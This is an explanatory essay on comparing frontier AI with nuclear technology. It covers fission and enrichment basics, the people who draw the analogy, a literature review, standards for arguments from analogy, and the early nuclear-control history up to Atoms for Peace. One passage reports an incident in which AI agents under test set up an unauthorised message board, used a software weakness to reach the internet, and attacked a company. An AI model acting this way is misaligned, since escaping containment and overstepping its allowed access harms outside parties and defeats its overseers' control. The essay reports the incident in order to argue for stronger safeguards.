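# Nuclear Technology as an Analogy for Frontier AI, and Atoms for Peace as a Model for Sharing It

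## What is being compared, and what the comparison is used for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Politicians, heads of AI companies and scholars often compare it with nuclear technology, which produced both power stations and atomic bombs. Both are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. Some writers also want to repeat Atoms for Peace, the programme that US President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953. Under it, the United States would help other countries with civilian nuclear technology, and those countries would accept limits on its military use. An AI version would give states access to models, chips or training on similar terms. Judging that idea takes some knowledge of both technologies, of the early nuclear era, and of what makes a comparison good evidence.

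### One fission technology, two products

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and two or three new neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. In a power reactor, operators hold this chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes, on average, one more. The heat boils water, and the steam turns a turbine. In a bomb, the chain reaction grows. If two neutrons from every fission each cause another, the number of fissions doubles at each step. Some eighty doublings split about a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

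The principle behind a nuclear bomb has been in textbooks for decades. The hard part of building one is getting fissile material, which can sustain a fast chain reaction. Uranium-235 is fissile, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Engineers therefore enrich uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while bomb designers want about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, and a plant that has reached 4% has already done well over half of the work of reaching 90%. Bombs can also use plutonium. Uranium-238 in a running reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists can then separate from the spent fuel.

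A country with a complete civilian fuel industry has much of what it would need for a bomb. Even a perfect bomb design is useless without the nuclear material, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs during the Second World War, spent most of its money on the plants that produced it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, treats just eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. It uses safeguards (accounting, seals, cameras and inspections) to track the material from site to site and check that nobody diverts it.

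The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership, but the plan failed at the United Nations. Congress also passed a law that year that kept nuclear information secret even from allies. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, and Congress loosened the secrecy law in 1954. The IAEA began work in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that recipients did not use it for weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under it, the five states that had already tested kept their weapons and promised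 to negotiate on disarmament, while all other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted safeguards and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

### How developers make a frontier model and release it

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. To train it, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the network. At each step the network predicts the next fragment of text, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, program and answer questions. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards it for following instructions, solving problems correctly and refusing some dangerous requests.

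Building a frontier AI model takes data, training methods and compute. Data and methods are information, and they spread easily. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips. A handful of companies design and manufacture these chips, and developers of frontier models use tens of thousands of them or more. Writers who look for an AI counterpart to fissile material usually choose the chips.

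Training produces a file of weights that fits on a few storage drives, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Most developers of frontier models keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can log them, block some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users of these open-weight models can run them on their own hardware and retrain them, including in ways that remove the developer's protections, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

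### Who makes the comparison, and what they mean

Public figures mean different things when they compare AI with nuclear technology. In 2019 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, likened the two as rare technologies "that are both promising and dangerous", which claims little beyond dual use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI are looking for a model for an institution to govern AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which opposes the analogy, quotes Gates and reports that Hassabis did not explicitly endorse the comparison when an interviewer raised it, but called for an international institution to govern AI and pointed to the IAEA as a guide. Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an international regulator on the IAEA's scale.

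Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, recommends the history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later worked on the Manhattan Project. He has also compared the most powerful AI models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 reports these remarks. It was read here in Minval Politika's Russian translation and through a Romanian news report, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. Both also name John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, among those who make the nuclear comparison. Musk's warning implies no particular policy. But a state can count, guard and decline to sell nuclear material, so anyone who accepts Amodei's comparison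 has reason to ask for the same controls on AI models.

When American officials compare AI to nuclear technology, they tend to think of the Manhattan Project. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Common Dreams opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) adds the November 2025 executive order that created the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme. The order compares the programme's task with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

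### What the comparison is for

People often use the nuclear analogy only to convey how much is at stake. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". *Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple, and warns against a return to the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Poneman (2024) accepts the comparison of scale but rejects the nuclear style of control. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, he writes that artificial general intelligence could shape the world as much as the bomb did, but that it is too late for governments to monopolise its development.

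Other writers try to explain why rivals keep racing when all of them might be safer if they slowed down. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies two games from Cold War strategy to the AI companies and to the United States and China. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and a collision is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who expects the other to keep going does better to swerve. Kluth thinks Chicken describes AI better because the crash could mean extinction. That may be right, but it depends on how likely an AI race is to end in catastrophe, and nuclear history provides no evidence on that point.

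People also draw different conclusions from the race comparison about what to do. The congressional commission wanted the United States to race and win. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's reply that "an AGI race is a suicide race". In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that he believes stabilised the Cold War.

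The analogy matters much more when someone proposes to copy an institution. The IAEA is the usual candidate, but Atoms for Peace is another. Cullen O'Keefe adapted it in 2024 as "Chips for Peace". *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the wartime Army as its model because Army engineers, police and counterintelligence units built the secret cities and secured the sites where the scientists worked. An obvious difficulty is that the US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and afterwards controlled the technology, while private companies lead in AI. For that reason, Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two projects "polar opposites".

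Nuclear history also serves as a warning, above all to scientists. The Federation of American Scientists, the think tank behind *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), was founded in November 1945 by builders of the first bombs, who believed that technically trained people have a duty to see their work put to good use. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* draws the lesson for AI that scientists have considerable influence and a moral responsibility to match. Another Common Dreams article observes that in both fields the people at the forefront were among the first to raise the alarm. It adds that during the war, secrecy suppressed nuclear scientists' dissent, and the fear of a German bomb served to justify their continued work.

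Scholars also use the precedent to make bold proposals discussable. If governments once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body, a proposal to put the most powerful AI under international control is at least not absurd.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by Uppsala University peace researcher Sophia Hatz, examines how the scholarly literature uses the comparison. Hatz searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "atoms for peace". She scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the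 nuclear domain for insight. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or argued for extending existing treaties to particular AI applications such as weapons. The final set contained 43 works.

These rules tilt the sample towards authors who expected to learn something from the comparison, since those who think it worthless are unlikely to study a nuclear case for recommendations. The restriction to English also leaves out anything scholars have published in Russian or Chinese, although both countries' experience matters in this field. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but weaker evidence that those uses succeed.

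Hatz sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. One group of works covers the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, to examine how societies first respond to a transformative technology. Its lessons are mostly cautionary, and several concern the failure of the Baruch Plan. In another group, on international security, Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole because AI, unlike a weapon, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Some build hybrid models instead. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race and found, unexpectedly, that in their model investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

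The remaining works are about institutions. Those on international agreements often discuss the IAEA, and most stress its limits as a model because software would be harder to monitor than uranium, private firms play a larger part, and governments share no view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. A newer group, on domestic safety regulation, borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations, which require an operator to demonstrate that risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic. Its proposals are also the easiest to carry out, since a national regulator does not need a rival power's consent.

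Her central finding is that authors use the analogy for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. They borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to describe AI competition and to say where it differs. They draw cautionary lessons from nuclear history, and they use the radical plans of the 1940s to widen the range of policies that people are willing to consider. She also notes that early studies drew on the 1940s, while recent ones more often draw on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. She suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

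### When an argument from analogy holds

Standards from philosophy and psychology help to separate these uses. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are similar. An argument from analogy adds an inference, whose conclusion never follows with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its general form: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T has Q, or something like it.

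Counting likenesses and subtracting differences fails as a way to judge such an argument, because many likenesses have no bearing on the conclusion. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, yet nobody would infer that congruent line segments do. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* argues more generally that shared properties, however many, do not by themselves support a further one, and that the argument needs extra premises.

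The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 what those premises should be. She wrote the source and the target as two columns, with likenesses and differences running across them. Causal relations run down the columns and connect the known features of the source with the feature being carried over to the target. Hesse required observable similarities between the two sides, a causal relation in the source that could plausibly hold in the target, and no known difference in anything essential to that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the demand for observable similarities too narrow and the demand for causation slightly too strict, since a strong statistical link is sometimes enough. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formal rule for good analogies. In Norton's account, whether an analogy is good depends entirely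 on the facts of the particular case.

Set out in Hesse's columns, the argument for repeating the nuclear bargain looks roughly like this:

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Civilian and dangerous uses | Civilian and dangerous uses |
| Likeness | A scarce physical input: fissile material | A scarce physical input: advanced chips |
| Difference | Governments built it first | Private companies lead |
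| Difference | A supplier cannot copy a kilogram of plutonium | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Not yet known | Inspectors can check how recipients use the material | Whether inspectors could check how recipients use AI |
| To carry over | States accept limits in return for access | States would accept limits in return for access |

The argument depends on why states accepted limits in the nuclear case, so comparing nuclear technology with AI row by row in the table settles little. If states accepted limits because suppliers controlled something they could not easily get elsewhere, the argument requires AI suppliers to hold a similar advantage, and the ease of copying weights becomes a serious objection. If they accepted limits mainly because an ally protected them or because they did not want a bomb, a monopoly on chips would achieve much less than the analogy suggests. The historical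 claim also needs its own evidence, since a bargain that failed in the nuclear case would be a poor model for AI.

An analogy needs less support if it aims to show only that an idea deserves investigation, rather than that it is probable. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Citing the 1940s to get a hearing for international control of AI is a similarly modest use of analogy. Proposing an agency modelled on the IAEA, and expecting it to work, requires more support. Its proponents cannot test the idea by experiment first, as Franklin could, and scholars in Hatz's review acknowledge that the nuclear age is a single case, with no record of what would have happened otherwise.

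### Does the analogy lead policy astray?

Critics think the comparison does harm even when its users mean well. AI Frontiers calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on nuclear technology, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz lists Klyman and Piliero (2024), *AI and the A-bomb*, among those who raise this objection and also point to the role of non-state actors in AI research. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, as translated by Minval Politika, the analogy also credits the nuclear order with successes that are still disputed. The historian Adam Tooze suspects that this generous view of the nuclear order is part of the analogy's appeal. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people turn to history when they are uncertain and find a story with a reassuring ending, in this case that statesmen managed the nuclear arms race.

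Gibbons made the most specific version of the charge in September 2026, writing in her subtitle that nuclear analogies "are steering AI policy off course". She tests the comparison on command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing, and finds it partly apt on command. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to very large-scale harm. But voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company heads answer to investors. Because of this difference, Gibbons argues for oversight and regulation that bind every developer.

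Gibbons compares safety practices in terms of "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Nuclear-armed states guard their weapons with soldiers and build in devices to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Her *War on the Rocks* essay describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, inside a closed computing environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, used a software weakness to reach the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Gibbons argues that if models are as dangerous as some experts say, they need the same surety as warheads, and that it is unclear whether anyone can provide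 it.

Hatz had answered this kind of criticism a year earlier, arguing that differences do not make a comparison useless, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is itself a lesson. Gibbons's own essay supports this. Its recommendations on command and safety come from differences between the two technologies, and without the nuclear standard of surety it would be harder to say what AI developers lack. Other sceptics also draw lessons from the comparison. In LaRoche and Panda (2026), *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode on what nuclear governance can and cannot teach, the speakers conclude that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the more urgent work is to govern the technology at home before trying for international frameworks.

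But Hatz's answer is limited, because cautionary lessons also depend on likeness, though less visibly. The Baruch Plan is a warning to AI negotiators against locking in one country's lead only if today's rivals would react to such a plan as the Soviet Union did. The argument that inspection will fail for AI because software leaves no physical trace depends on knowing that such traces made nuclear inspection work. In Hesse's terms, both lessons need the causal relations in the nuclear column, just as a proposal to copy the IAEA does. Hatz grants that her functions need "some minimal commonality", but cautionary lessons need more than that phrase suggests.

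Hatz and Gibbons also look at different people. Hatz reviewed scholars, who usually state the differences before drawing a lesson, while Gibbons is worried about officials, who say "Manhattan Project 2" without stating any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar danger in science, where a misleading analogy can become entrenched because researchers go on to produce data that fit it. A government that thinks of AI as a race for a bomb might fund fast, secret development, and its rivals' response could then make the race real. Gibbons's examples show that officials talk this way, but not that they would have chosen differently without the analogy, since commercial rivalry and competition with China already give them reasons to hurry.

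## Secrecy and international ownership: the answers tried before 1953

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American officials knew that other countries would eventually build them but disagreed about when. They could guard their knowledge and try to stay ahead, reach an agreement directly with the Soviet Union, or hand the dangerous parts of the technology to an international body. The government kept its knowledge secret throughout, dropped the idea of a direct agreement within months, and proposed international ownership to the United Nations in 1946.

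### Secrecy and the 1946 Act

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the United States would be much safer, and world peace more likely, if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Secrecy was one way to keep that lead, and Congress wrote it into law in August 1946.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. The Act also created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. A physicist's new idea about bomb design was restricted as soon as he had it, without anyone classifying it, and stayed restricted until the Commission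 released it. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Civilian technology therefore remained restricted along with military technology until Congress changed the law in 1954.

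The ban applied to Britain too, although British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project as junior partners. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war. Roosevelt's science administrator, Vannevar Bush, complained in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had negotiated without advice from the Americans who had studied the question. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) add that most policymakers never heard of the agreement. Their study, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examines the years 1943 to 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI. Truman ignored the agreement when he found out about it, and Britain went on to build a bomb by itself.

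### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years, through both its own research and spying. Much of the science was public before anyone managed to hide it. In April 1939, physicists in Paris published measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started nuclear programmes.

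Spies then corrected Soviet mistakes. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium is mixed evenly with a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down, and had concluded that these would need enriched uranium, which they did not have. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were designing reactors for natural uranium, so they reconsidered and almost immediately found the right layout, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator. Spies also told them of plutonium's value for a bomb. The most important of several informants was Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team on the Manhattan Project. Without these informants, the Soviet Union would probably still have built a bomb within a few more years.

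In Ord's view, one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. A government that starts such a programme has to commit money without knowing how much will be enough, and if it stops too early it has nothing to show for the expense. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb could be built. Stalin already knew about the American project, but after the bombing he greatly expanded his own. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) concludes that secrecy about the general facts did not prevent the arms race, and that the use of the bomb spurred it on.

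In August 1945 the US government also published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the project. Groves supported publication because the report drew a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it especially helpful to the Soviet programme, but Ord thinks it added little to what Soviet spies had already supplied. Both may be right, because few people saw the spies' reports, while the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the Smyth Report, enough for people across a whole industry.

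Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would serve as a moderator. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, never found their error, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. But Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it, so it is hard to say how much credit Szilard's efforts deserve.

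Groves also tried to monopolise the raw material. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. But low-grade ore was too common for anyone to control, and uranium captured in Germany let the Soviet Union start its first plutonium reactor about a year sooner.

Hatz reports that Ord draws on these leaks to reject proposals that AI developers leave safety research until shortly before they can build very powerful AI, then use their lead to do it. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, he expects key ideas to escape and rivals to stay close behind. The bomb project is stronger evidence that ideas escape than that rivals stay close behind. The Soviet Union had many of the essential ideas by 1945 but still needed four years to build a bomb, because it also had to find uranium and build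 plants. Scientific work took only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's money. AI might be easier or harder to protect, depending on what leaks. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and could catch up much faster than Stalin did, while someone who learns only the training method still has to get the chips.

### What secrecy cost the United States

Secrecy also misled the American government. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on the effort to buy up uranium, a state secret he would not discuss. But Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules stifled their dissent, and the public trusted Groves because he was the person most likely to know.

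Even war planners worked without basic facts. In January 1946 a military committee drew up a plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy can ruin an organisation's ability to deliberate, and they advise governments to draw on a wide range of views before extending secrecy. The evidence for this is good, since people inside the government had the right answer but could not get it properly considered.

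A better forecast would not necessarily have produced a better policy. Some American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think that overconfidence in the American lead helped hold such ideas back, and that reliable intelligence on Soviet progress might have set off a war. Ignorance of that progress may therefore have weakened the case for a preventive strike as well as the case for negotiation.

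### Stimson's proposal to approach Moscow

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had once hoped to trade atomic information for political freedom inside the Soviet Union, but he gave up that idea in September 1945. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) explained that the Soviets would resent such a demand so much that it would make an agreement less likely.

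He expected them to have the bomb in four to twenty years, and thought the exact date mattered less than whether they would then be willing partners. If the United States approached them now, it would be gambling on their good faith and might help them build bombs a little sooner. If it kept negotiating about everything else with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", they would become more suspicious and work harder to catch up. He judged the second risk greater. He wrote that the chief lesson of his long life was that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

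Stimson proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The United States would lock away its existing bombs, and none of the three countries would use one in war unless all three consented. They might also exchange the benefits of atomic energy for commercial or humanitarian purposes, an early version of the bargain Eisenhower later offered to a much wider group. Stimson wanted Washington to make the offer directly to Moscow, after talking to the British, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a conference with many small countries.

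Truman's Cabinet discussed the memorandum later that month, just before Stimson retired. Some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe blame this partly on the listeners' unfamiliarity with the subject and partly on Stimson, whose proposal was unclear and included no inspections or penalties. In November Truman instead joined the leaders of Britain and Canada in calling for a United Nations commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes took the idea to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed. The commission led to the kind of debate among many nations that Stimson had warned against.

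Nobody can know whether Stimson's approach would have worked. He was probably right that openness would give away little, given how much Soviet spies had already delivered. But his argument also assumed that Soviet policy depended on how the Americans behaved, and the evidence suggests otherwise. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to a bomb after August 1945, and that he saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract information.

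### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, to study how international control might work. The committee passed the task to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, did much of the drafting. Seven weeks later the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

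The consultants believed that inspections alone could not hold nations to a promise not to make bombs. Mines, enrichment plants and reactors also have civilian uses, so inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with them. They proposed to take these activities away from governments. A new Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and the plants that turned it into fissile material. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be in violation whatever the reason, so inspectors would not have to judge intent. The Authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff would know what to look for.

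Countries could still run power reactors and do research under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which contained added isotopes meant to make it useless for bombs. It would also spread its own plants across several countries, so that no single country would gain a decisive advantage if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory.

The line between safe and dangerous activities depended heavily on denaturing, which meant adding isotopes to make nuclear material unusable in bombs. Scientists soon questioned the method, and in April the State Department had to respond publicly. Its press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), describes how Groves called together Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered. The report itself had already acknowledged that a country with the right plant and skills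 could remove the added isotopes. Uranium diluted with uranium-238 can't be used in a bomb until someone enriches it again, and plutonium from ordinary power reactors can still be made to explode.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its advantages in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The consultants conceded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that any control plan would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, but they considered this acceptable because the monopoly would end anyway. The committee deliberately set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

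### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. His plan began with a survey of uranium resources, including those of the Soviet Union.

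Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a different plan on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns mines and plants | An international authority | The authority runs dangerous activities; companies may mine and refine | Each country |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date set | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
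| Penalties | Left open | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own violators; the veto remains |

Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, which was probably their least important disagreement. As Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, if a major power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. The order in which each side made its concessions mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch's plan required them to disclose this information at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. The Soviet plan had the opposite problem, since it would have required the Americans to disarm before any system of control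 had proved effective.

In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American-backed plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions in practice ended the plan's chances, because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks continued to no effect, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

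### Why international control failed

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals will take the same view of AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to a broader reluctance to give up sovereignty. Some historians doubt that the Americans were serious. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a compromise, and one historian has suggested that he may have designed the plan as propaganda.

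These explanations differ on whether a better plan could have succeeded. If Baruch's changes were to blame, the original report should have had a real chance, but it also let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. If the problem was the unequal order of concessions, a plan with simultaneous ones might have worked, but neither government proposed one. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, no plan would have worked. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

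Zaidi and Dafoe believe that there were more than enough reasons for the negotiations to fail, and that clearer policymaking would not have saved them. They emphasise that even sincere negotiators would have struggled to agree on inspections, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to strike. Stalin also feared that foreign inspectors would weaken his control at home. His determination to build a bomb seems the strongest single explanation, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians have studied the Soviet side relatively little, so how much his determination mattered is uncertain.

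The warning from Boudreaux and colleagues still holds, but more narrowly. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process, so the complaint about unfairness was real, even if a fairer plan would also have failed. But nine countries besides the United States voted for the plan, although it would have left them without bombs for good. Most had little prospect of building one soon, and many depended on American help. A proposal that preserves one country's lead may therefore win over many countries but not the one rival that could catch up.

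### Lessons from a single episode

Zaidi and Dafoe are struck by how far the idea of international control got. The only country with the bomb officially proposed to give it up, with support from scientists, diplomats and some foreign-policy realists. They attribute this to the shock of the new weapon and to a feeling, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed. Support then fell quickly. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 led much of the public to favour military control of atomic energy. By the middle of that year Truman's administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and in 1947 Oppenheimer himself urged the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

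Support for international control may also have been shallower than official policy suggested. In October 1945, 67% of Americans polled wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% favoured control through the UN Security Council. Advocates of international control over AI could likewise find much more support for the goal than for the institutions needed to achieve it. They also cannot count on the conditions that helped in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments may have to act on a future technology before its dangers are as obvious as those of the atomic bomb were after Hiroshima.

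All of this comes from one episode, which might have ended differently if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn more from the many decisions along the way than from the final failure. That gives readers more to observe, but the decisions were not independent, because the same few people made many of them and the same distrust shaped them all. Ord can compare five national programmes on technical questions, but on leaks he too depends mainly on one case, since only the Soviet Union spied on such a scale. Researchers at RAND compare nuclear technology with the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. This guards against treating a peculiarity of the 1940s as a general rule, though it cannot show what Stalin would have accepted.

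The essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively suggests that a limited agency with specific powers may be more achievable for AI than a single international monopoly. The creation of the IAEA in 1957 fits that view. But by then both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and joining the agency did not require either to give any up. The agency's limited scope and the end of the American monopoly probably both made agreement easier, but one case cannot show which mattered more.

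## Atoms for Peace: the offer, its terms and what it became

By 1953 neither secrecy nor a plan for international ownership had stopped nuclear technology from spreading. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, Canada was running a large research reactor, and Norway and the Netherlands, which had played no part in the Manhattan Project, had built a reactor together. Dwight Eisenhower, who became US president that January, wanted a proposal that did not depend on keeping secrets or on the Soviet Union letting in inspectors first. He presented one to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December.

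### What Eisenhower proposed

Much of Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) is about the danger of nuclear war. He told the delegates that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945, and that its stockpile was many times more powerful than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. The American monopoly had ended, and he expected other countries, "possibly all others", to acquire the knowledge eventually. He warned that even a huge lead in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

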